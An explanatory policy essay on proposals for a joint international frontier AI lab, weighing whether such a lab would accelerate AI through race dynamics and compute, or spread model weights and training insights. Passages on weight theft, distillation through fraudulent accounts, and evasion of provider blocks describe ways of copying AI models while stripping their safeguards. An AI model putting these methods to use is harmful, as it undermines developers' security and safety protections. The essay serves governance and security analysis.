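# Would a Joint International Frontier AI Lab Speed Up AI or Spread Dangerous Knowledge?

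## What is a joint international frontier AI lab?

A joint international frontier AI lab is a laboratory that several states set up, fund and govern together, with or without companies, to work on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. No such lab is running yet. Most advocates call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states share near Geneva. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used it in the city in 2017.

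Two rather different worries lead people to the idea. One is money. The Centre for Future Generations, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, put the price of a world-class AI developer at €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The Brussels think tank added that the best AI chips cost more than any single European company or country can afford. (Germany or France could presumably find the money if they wanted to badly enough. The claim is really about what governments are willing to pay alone.)

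The other worry is a race in which, according to Goldstein and Salib (2025), the participants believe that the winner will "rule the world". Their paper, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argues that the United States and China would both do better to back one leading lab together. If both own the leading project, neither has to fear that the other will win or has a reason to skip safety work to get ahead.

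These motives are hard to reconcile. A lab that Europe founds to catch up adds a competitor to the race, while a lab meant to end the race has to reduce the number of competitors by merging or banning them. Much of the confusion about joint labs comes from treating these as the same project.

Developers train a frontier model by running a program that makes predictions over enormous quantities of data and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each batch of errors. The finished model consists of these weights, so anyone who copies the file containing them has the model without paying for the training. Compute is the computing power used in training, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple calculation on two numbers. Algorithmic insights are knowledge about how to train a model, such as which architecture to choose, how to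 prepare the data, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Better insights let a developer produce the same model with less compute.

Chips, model weights and algorithmic insights differ in how easily they move. The chips for a frontier model fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, the weights fit on a few disks, and a researcher can take an algorithmic insight home in memory. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous models, or of the knowledge to make them, to more states or groups.

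### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has listed what it thinks made CERN work, and Science|Business reproduces the list in *The European Commission is playing with words*. A treaty founded CERN and binds its members to fund it, which lets projects run for decades. No company or single government controls it, and it takes only public money. Each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.

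Few of the proposals and projects now called a "CERN for AI" look like that. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects in 2026 and found at least four meanings of the term: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. This summary comes from a reply to the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The commenter says they wrote the reply with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the wording of the four headings may not be exact.

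Two existing projects associated with the phrase "CERN for AI" do not aim to build a frontier model. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes ICAIN, the International Computing and AI Network, as a "CERN for AI", but ICAIN is a decentralised network whose partners pool computing power, data and talent. Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. The Commission responded with RAISE, which has no central site and concerns the use of AI in scientific research, as Science|Business reports in *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*.

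Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, uses "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* to mean something far bigger, a merger of frontier AI efforts into a single, highly secure project. He grants that the label doesn't specify the project's goals, its members, or whether it would replace existing projects or work beside them. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) leaves CERN out of its title and approaches the lab as a set of design considerations, which seems more useful.

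### Two questions that sort the designs

Two design choices matter most for whether a joint lab is dangerous. The first is whether it trains its own frontier models (a building design) or only studies how to make AI safe (a safety-only design). The second is whether its members ban frontier training everywhere else (an exclusive lab) or companies and national projects continue alongside it (an additional lab).

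Proposals for additional labs that would build AI have the most political support, at least in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at the same cost of €30–35 billion for its first three years. American and Chinese developers would continue as before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle-sized "bridge powers" build AI together before they become more dependent on the United States and China, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. European governments have now started work on a lab of this kind, the European Future AI Initiative, described in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

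An additional lab could also leave building models to others. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, suggests that a CERN for AI might arrange access to the companies' models, so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness in a way that no single lab can. Some leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have voluntarily promised to let selected researchers examine their models, but Chatham House doubts that these promises mean much without regulation to back them.

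The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would have states allow very high-risk AI to be built only in an international joint lab. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. States would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

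That leaves an exclusive lab that only studies safety. States would ban frontier training everywhere, including at their own lab, and fund its safety research until they could lift the ban. Nobody seems to have proposed quite this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest. It proposes that states agree to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available, but it doesn't propose a lab.

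### The Frontier AI Collaborative and the AI Safety Project

The distinction between building and safety-only labs is less sharp than this sorting suggests. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible institutions, two of which fall on opposite sides of it.

The paper lists eleven authors from companies and universities. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe were at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage was at OpenAI. Robert Trager was at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Duncan Snidal was at Nuffield College, Oxford. Yoshua Bengio was at the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, Allison Carnegie at Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Margaret Levi at Stanford. Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute,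 and worked for OpenAI as an independent contractor. Trager was the only author from GovAI, and the paper is not an official GovAI position.

The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would be an international partnership of public bodies and companies that obtains cutting-edge AI and widens access to it. It might do this without training any models, by buying access from existing developers or funding them to make suitable systems, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. It could instead build its own systems, though Ho and colleagues mark this function only as "maybe".

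Ho and colleagues see two possible uses for the Collaborative. The more modest is to reach people whom commercial AI serves poorly because the systems lack their languages or cost too much. The more speculative is to offer the Collaborative's technology to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. States might also be less afraid of falling behind in the AI race if a neutral coalition had capable systems of its own. Ho and colleagues have reservations about both uses, because poor countries lack infrastructure and training as well as access, and distributing powerful general-purpose systems may spread dangerous ones.

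The AI Safety Project, by contrast, would do technical research on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues modelled it on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. Europe's model-building lab is also modelled on CERN, but the Project would build no frontier models. It would have large amounts of compute, its own engineers, and access to leading models through agreements with the companies that make them. Governments need not run it. The case for it is that safety research is a public good, which everyone benefits from and few want to pay for, and that a prestigious, well-equipped institution could attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

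Their main doubt is about staffing. Safety researchers may do their best work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and a company that loses researchers to the Project has fewer left in-house. Dual appointments would help somewhat. The companies would also have to give outsiders access to their most valuable property.

The line between a Collaborative and a Safety Project is blurry. Ho and colleagues expect that a Collaborative would also do safety research, and that with more resources it could become a world-leading Safety Project. It is just as easy to imagine a Safety Project becoming more like a Collaborative, since its researchers would need frontier models to study.

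### MAGIC

The fullest account of an exclusive lab is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a short paper by Jason Hausenloy (UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore), Andrea Miotti (the AI company Conjecture) and Claire Dennis (Princeton University). It proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want a monopoly because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting the finished model would come too late. Someone has to monitor the training itself and be able to stop it. MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

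To keep MAGIC exclusive, member states would impose a moratorium that outlaws every training run outside it that uses more than a set amount of compute. They would order cloud companies, which already track the size of customers' jobs, to block such runs, and they would verify one another's enforcement. Later they would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that don't join or that break the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

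Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which they thought appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that year, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so one chip would take about 30 years to reach the threshold. A thousand chips would take 12 days at full speed, and in practice perhaps a month.

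Compute is convenient to regulate because chips are physical and easy to detect, but a fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't affect a limit set in FLOP. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let developers match the performance of a previously prohibited model while staying under the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which works but requires policing a growing number of people who use less and less hardware.

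The safety feature is the most unusual part. MAGIC would start by experimenting on the largest existing models, which were at GPT-4's level at the time, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. It would first try to build a provably safe model that matches existing capabilities. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

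Taken literally, this rule might block MAGIC at the first step. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lacked substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures, and that such designs carry a "safety tax" in lost performance. MAGIC could therefore spend years without training a frontier model, which would make it similar to the safety-only exclusive lab that nobody has proposed.

They want the lab to be one of the best-guarded facilities on Earth, with computers cut off from outside networks, staff who know only their own part of the work, background checks, lifestyle monitoring, and secrecy agreements with prison as a possible penalty. Scientists who left could not take up similar AI work elsewhere. They give Singapore as an example of a suitably neutral site. They admit that so much centralisation could slow safety research, and allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated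 labs instead.

The lab would be collective through a treaty that any country could join, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical results from narrow systems. To balance openness with secrecy, as many states as possible would join the moratorium, but only a few selected researchers would have access to the most advanced work.

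Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the laws and rules that would enforce the ban. They only sketch a route, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoriums that later grow into a treaty. This is a large gap because without the ban, MAGIC would be just another lab. They also don't name a body that would decide whether a model counts as proven safe.

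*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but that their chief executives would never agree to it. The lab that politicians might fund, it says, would trail the frontier and do little for safety. It argues instead for binding red lines and an inspection agency.

### The three charges

Critics raise three objections to joint labs. The first is that public money and pooled talent could push the frontier forward faster, or add a competitor to the race that the lab was meant to calm. The second is that scientists and officials from many countries would work close to weights and algorithmic insights that a handful of companies now hold, and some of them would take what they learned home. The third is that a lab belonging to many governments may in practice be accountable to none of them. How serious each objection is depends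 on the lab's design. MAGIC would have no lawful rival to race against and no outside lab of equal skill to notice its mistakes, while a European catch-up lab would have many of both.

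## Would a joint lab speed up AI development or slow it down?

Governments usually pool resources to get something done faster. A joint lab would slow AI down only if it also removed competitors, or got far enough ahead of them that it could stop and check its work without being overtaken. Supporters and critics mostly disagree about whether either would happen.

### How a joint lab could speed things up

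States can pay for more than companies can. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out one plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he presents as unfinished. A coalition of democracies would hire one or more existing companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Governments could commit years ahead to buying chips, making it less risky for manufacturers to expand. They could also commission power plants and waive planning rules.

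MacAskill concedes that a joint lab would accelerate AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a lab that could triple the size of the largest run would reach that scale roughly nine months early, and a lab that could increase it tenfold would do so roughly 18 months early. The real gain might be smaller, since a treaty wouldn't get chip factories built any sooner.

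Combining talent would add to this effect. Brundage points out that the best cybersecurity engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project today, and possibly not the one with the most advanced models. The same is true of people who know how to make models more capable. If two companies had each found a different half of the useful tricks, they would have all of them after a merger.

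A joint lab that works alongside existing companies also adds a competitor. It bids for the same chips and researchers, so in the short run some of its progress is offset by slower progress at those companies. Over several years, though, its orders help pay for more chip factories and its jobs draw more people into the field.

Rivals outside the lab may race harder. Forethought lists this as a drawback of its own plan for a coalition of democracies, which is less likely than a project led by the United Nations to include China. Leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Secrecy would make this worse, because outsiders could mistake a very secretive project for an attempt to get ahead of them, Brundage warns.

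Europe is already investing in its own AI infrastructure in response to the United States and China. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion towards seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the plan became more urgent as European leaders worried about depending on foreign technology. An American-led joint lab that left out China would presumably push China to invest more in its own AI too.

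### How it could slow things down

A joint lab might slow AI development because it could pause without being overtaken. Several companies are now at similar levels, so any one that stops for three months to investigate a worrying result may lose its place. If the leading companies worked in one project, they would have no close rival to overtake them. Brundage adds that a small project couldn't catch up with a leader that was far enough ahead, even by ignoring safety altogether, so it would have less reason to try.

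Forethought proposes creating such a lead by treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity, while those that refused would lose AI-related trade. The project would reach powerful AI sooner, but it could go slowly at the most dangerous stage. MacAskill thinks even the freedom to stop for a few months would be very valuable.

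A joint lab that pauses for safety work may not slow AI development overall. Suppose larger training runs put the coalition 18 months ahead of schedule, and it then spends 18 months on pauses. Powerful AI would arrive at about the same time as it would have anyway, but researchers would get their extra time when they have dangerous systems to study, which is probably when safety work is most useful. This depends on the lab actually pausing. If it does the larger runs and then finds reasons to continue, it will only have sped up AI development.

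Brundage would reverse the order. His coalition would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable states, then work out how to keep much more intelligent systems safe, and only then push capabilities forward, so that it doesn't speed up AI before the safety work is done. But the coalition could fall behind, because companies outside it would keep improving their models while it worked on security. The plan makes sense if the leading companies join early, but much less if only the trailing ones do.

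Getting leaders to join requires trust that governments don't have at the start. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that states could build it by raising their investment in steps. A state that distrusts its partners can invest a little at first, see whether they do the same, and lose little if they don't. Compute suits this well because partners can count chips. But this approach takes time, and the joint lab stays small for the first few steps while the race continues outside it.

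### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument about competitors into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because being careful slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 exposes everyone to a 30% risk.

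A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the teams don't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means each considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6, and both know it. At full enmity, the runner-up will take any risk to win. It can drop its safety to zero and score 0.6, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of about 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to overtake it, and would rather let the leader win than take that much risk. The risk of disaster falls to 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

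Solving the model for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives these average risks:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, teams know everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so can more information about the teams' capabilities. Teams that know where everyone stands cut safety by exactly as much as they need to compete. A team that doesn't know even its own capability takes less risk, because cutting safety often wouldn't change whether it wins.

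In the model, whether a merger reduces risk depends on which teams merge. With five teams at full enmity that know one another's capabilities, the average risk is 83%. If the top three merge, and the merged team is only as capable as its best member, the risk falls to 50% because the nearest rival is now the team that used to be fourth. If the bottom three merge without becoming more capable, the risk stays at 83% because the leader still has the same runner-up.

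A new competitor matters only if it gets close to the leader. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a joint lab that enters at 0.5 has no effect. One that enters at 0.7 halves the lead and raises the risk from 80% to 90%.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model doesn't represent time, so it shows how carelessly the winner builds AI but not when. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and enough caution removes the risk entirely, though nobody knows whether that is possible. Teams also can't share safety research or sign agreements. The lack of agreements matters most for the result about information, because a treaty that limits AI needs inspectors who know what everyone is doing. In the model, that knowledge can only make teams more reckless, but in reality it might let them agree to stop.

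### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe is about to test an additional lab through the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée, the states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and the lab will combine public computing capacity with private investment.

The lab will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the lab will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. That is a small budget for a frontier lab, given that the Centre for Future Generations wanted €30–35 billion for the first three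 years of its proposed European lab.

Descriptions of the mission vary. Telecompaper describes frontier models that would reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes open research into new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) describes the project only as an effort to speed up AI development.

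The last description sits awkwardly beside the Commission's other positions. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had called for slower development of frontier models in September, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Two days before the launch, an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). On that timetable EFAI would have between 5 and 14 months left when it opened. (One can want the leaders to slow down and Europe to catch up at the same time, of course. The leaders may find this less persuasive.)

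EFAI may have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA. This figure is uncertain because AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report, no person read it before publication, and it states the figure in the conditional. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running all year. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, or about 40% of an H100's peak, they would perform 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year.

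European governments could provide that many chips. Axner (2026) counted about 30,000 AI chips in the machines of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, with another 27,000 on the way. EFAI's reported share would equal a fifth of the total, although many of the older chips are slower than an H100.

EFAI would also have enough compute to do serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, and EFAI could do about 35 runs of that size every year. But the leading companies now use far more. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Matching that would take all of EFAI's compute for three and a half years. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but if the trend of four- to fivefold growth a year has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use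 several times 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and EFAI would need decades to match one.

Critics expect a politically realistic European lab to stay two or three model generations behind unless the leaders pause. This is a judgement, but the arithmetic supports it. If EFAI opened in spring 2027 and spent its whole first year of compute on a single model, the training run would finish in 2028 and be about as large as the biggest runs at the end of 2024.

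The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint* is more optimistic and claims that middle powers can reach the frontier by working together. EFAI in its present form is weak evidence for this, but Europe's planned gigafactories support the claim a little. Each of the seven should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to McNeil. If one gigafactory spent a year on a single training run, it would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at the same speed per chip, and newer chips are faster. Europe may therefore have the hardware for a training run near the frontier in a few years, but governments would have to take it away from the businesses it is meant to serve.

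The objection that EFAI can't catch up weakens the fear that it would accelerate AI development. If critics are right that EFAI will trail by years, it won't threaten the leaders, so they will have no reason to cut corners because of it. But if the *Blueprint* is right, a lab of this type could get close enough to the leaders to make the race worse.

I would not call a trailing EFAI harmless, though, because its research is supposed to be open.

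 A better training method that EFAI published would help companies with far more chips at least as much as it helped Europe.

EFAI might also be useful as a bargaining chip. Forethought suggests that other democracies could push the United States towards a joint project by threatening to build their own, an "Airbus for AGI", and to race faster if they had to. An additional lab could therefore lead to an exclusive one. But the threat works only if the lab looks capable of joining the race, and that capability also makes the lab dangerous.

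### Would a ban on outside training hold?

An exclusive lab would not add another competitor, because the others would be outlawed. Its effect on the speed of AI development therefore depends on the ban. MAGIC, the proposed lab with a monopoly on advanced AI, would ban outside training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The industry has already far exceeded that limit. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times MAGIC's threshold, so even more must exceed the threshold itself. Meta released the weights of one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, for anyone to download. A treaty signed now could stop new training runs of that size but couldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

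Better algorithms weaken the limit further. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it has fallen by a factor of about 23 in the three years since Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC. A developer who stayed just within the limit today could therefore match a model that needed 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023. That is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, the level at which MAGIC was meant to start.

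The reductions that Hausenloy and colleagues planned would have to bring the limit down to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to cancel out three years of progress. A hundred H100s can perform that much computation in under two weeks. Inspectors could probably still find most clusters of that size, though there are a great many of them. Forethought also considers a scenario in which AI research speeds up so much that algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The limit would then have to fall to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about seven hours, and no inspectorate could enforce a limit that low.

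These figures assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a ban as they do now, which is probably too pessimistic. Companies look for better training methods because they expect to use them in large runs, and they test many of them in fairly large experiments. A ban would remove much of the reason to look for better methods and prevent some of the experiments. So it could hold for several years if the states also monitored research, but a fixed limit in a treaty wouldn't hold for long.

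### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the decision in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

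The estimate is a reason not to rely on individual companies to slow down on their own, but it doesn't show that slowing down is hopeless. It covers one company delaying one training run while its competitors carried on. Dangerous capabilities arrive when the first developer reaches them, and a competitor can still get there first. A ban that bound every developer would remove that problem.

Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company should start its run in January with better methods than it has now. If every developer postponed its large runs for six weeks but kept experimenting, they would all recover some of the lost time afterwards, so the halt would gain less than six weeks. A joint lab whose members banned only the largest runs would have the same weakness. To gain close to the full length of a pause, the states would also have to limit compute for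 experiments, including those at their own lab.

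## Would a joint lab spread model weights and dangerous know-how?

Secrets can leave an AI lab in three ways. A thief can copy the model weights, a researcher can take algorithmic insights home, and an outsider with ordinary access to the lab's model can train another model to imitate it. A safeguard against one of these often does little to prevent the others.

### Weights, insights and imitation

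Weights are the easiest to guard because they form one large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes about nine days to send at 10 megabits a second. Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic therefore gives staff time to notice a theft. If the data centre has no outside connection, a thief has to carry the weights past the guards on a disk.

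Weights are more exposed while a model is running because chips normally work on them unencrypted. Confidential computing protects them by processing them in a sealed-off part of the hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what matters most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers still have to design and build, came eighth.

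An insight can leave a lab without anyone copying a file. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention the four-word prompt "think step by step", which made a language model much better at many tasks. Some developers now put the phrase in their models' standing instructions.

Insights can also save a rival a lot of compute. Suppose a leading lab halves the compute it needs for a given performance every eight months, roughly the industry's pace, and keeps its methods secret. A rival that learned a year's worth of those methods could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute.

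The safeguards against leaks of know-how are vetting, secrecy agreements, bans on working for rivals, and limiting each researcher's knowledge to part of the work. All have weaknesses. Researchers who can't compare notes make slower progress, and the state that gains from a leak may be the one that has to enforce the secrecy agreement. Leaks are also hard to prove, because the rival may have had the same idea independently. Stolen weights go out of date, whereas a good training method improves every later model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers protecting algorithmic secrets probably more neglected than protecting weights.

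Stolen weights could be useful to a criminal group, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Stolen insights mainly help states and companies that already have a lot of chips.

Competitors can imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons.

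A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) later described the same practice on a larger scale. It names six Chinese companies and describes how they spread requests across cloud providers and resellers, switching routes when a developer blocked one. A lab can check customers' identities, limit their requests and hide the model's reasoning, but it can't stop imitation completely while many people can use the model.

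### Sharing the benefits without the model

A joint lab has to give its members something in return for their money. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership to widen access to cutting-edge AI. It would either spread AI's benefits widely or put the technology under the control of a broad coalition. They see a dilemma, because both approaches could also spread dangerous technology if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and easy to copy.

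The dilemma is hardest to resolve for the projects that might do the most good. The Collaborative could use AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure or to give experts a head start in studying dangerous systems. But it would probably have to build these tools from highly capable general-purpose models, whose source code and algorithms could do exceptional damage in the wrong hands.

Ho and colleagues would give the Collaborative a clear mandate, make sure its members understand the risks of each model, and restrict the movement of weights. They would also exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that accept common rules. Restricting membership conflicts with another of their aims, which is to use access to AI as a reward for joining those rules. The states that most need persuading may be the ones the Collaborative has most reason to exclude.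 Ho and colleagues leave open whether anyone can balance the two aims.

MAGIC, the proposed lab with a monopoly on advanced AI, would prioritize secrecy. Cutting its computers off from the internet would protect the weights, and would prevent imitation as long as nobody outside the lab used the models. Vetting, compartmentalization and secrecy agreements are meant to keep insights inside the lab. Hausenloy and colleagues cite precedents for such rules, including a high-containment laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology whose research groups work independently of one another.

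They admit that including more countries may weaken security, since each one brings more people to vet. They also admit that the safety research itself could be risky to share. MAGIC might try to make AI safer by getting the same abilities out of smaller "black boxes", meaning models whose workings nobody understands. If the method leaked, developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore review its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

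To limit the first problem, MAGIC would let every country join the ban but allow only a few scientists to do the research. It would choose them for expertise, security and freedom from conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as those criteria allow. Countries with no scientists in the lab would still have reasons to join, because they would share the economic benefits and live in a safer world.

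This works well while MAGIC shares only results. A member state can learn very little from a new drug about the model used to find it. But Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to eventually move to general-purpose systems, which member states might then deploy. MAGIC would then face the same dilemma as the Collaborative.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a lab led by the United States and run with its allies and private companies. Belfield compares two ways of giving members access to a general-purpose model. The lab could keep the model in a central location and let users in every member country send it requests through an interface. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer its own interface.

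The central interface is safer than local copies because the weights stay in one place, although users could still imitate the model. Local copies respond faster and don't leave members dependent on a server in the United States, but each copy is another target. If each site had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of a loss from at least one of ten sites would be about 18%.

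Belfield likens the transfer to an enrichment plant supplying uranium to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes the transfer look safer than it is. Fuel for an ordinary power station needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the transferred model is already finished. Inspectors can also weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. Belfield would have inspectors watch for copying and for changes that give the model dangerous abilities, but both are harder to detect than missing uranium.

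### Khan and Fuchs

The closest precedent for a leak from a joint lab is probably Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the programme, and in 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, and later led the enrichment programme behind Pakistan's nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

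Khan's case supports the critics because he got access to the designs when one partner shared them with another and they needed translating. Pakistan wasn't a member, so excluding untrustworthy states would not have kept him out. However, a national programme can also hire a careless subcontractor, and better vetting might have stopped Khan without ending the partnership.

His case also shows that stolen knowledge isn't enough by itself. Pakistan still had to buy or make the parts and get the centrifuges to work, which took years. Someone who took a frontier lab's methods home would similarly need chips and engineers. If members of an exclusive lab could really prevent large training runs elsewhere, they would also make stolen methods less useful.

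Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as part of a British scientific mission. He was a German refugee who had become a British citizen, and the Americans relied largely on British assurances about him. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

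Hausenloy and colleagues nevertheless cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept. They write that the American military concealed the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. (The government announced the bomb in August 1945.) The military did hide the project's nature from most of the public and even most of its workers, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, the country best placed to use the secret.

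Compartments limited what most of those workers could give away, but some people, including Fuchs, had to understand how the parts fitted together. The researchers who direct a frontier training run would also need to understand how the parts of their project fit together. Excluding the British wouldn't have solved the problem either. Belfield notes that several of the Soviet Union's atomic spies were American, although he thinks Fuchs was perhaps the most important.

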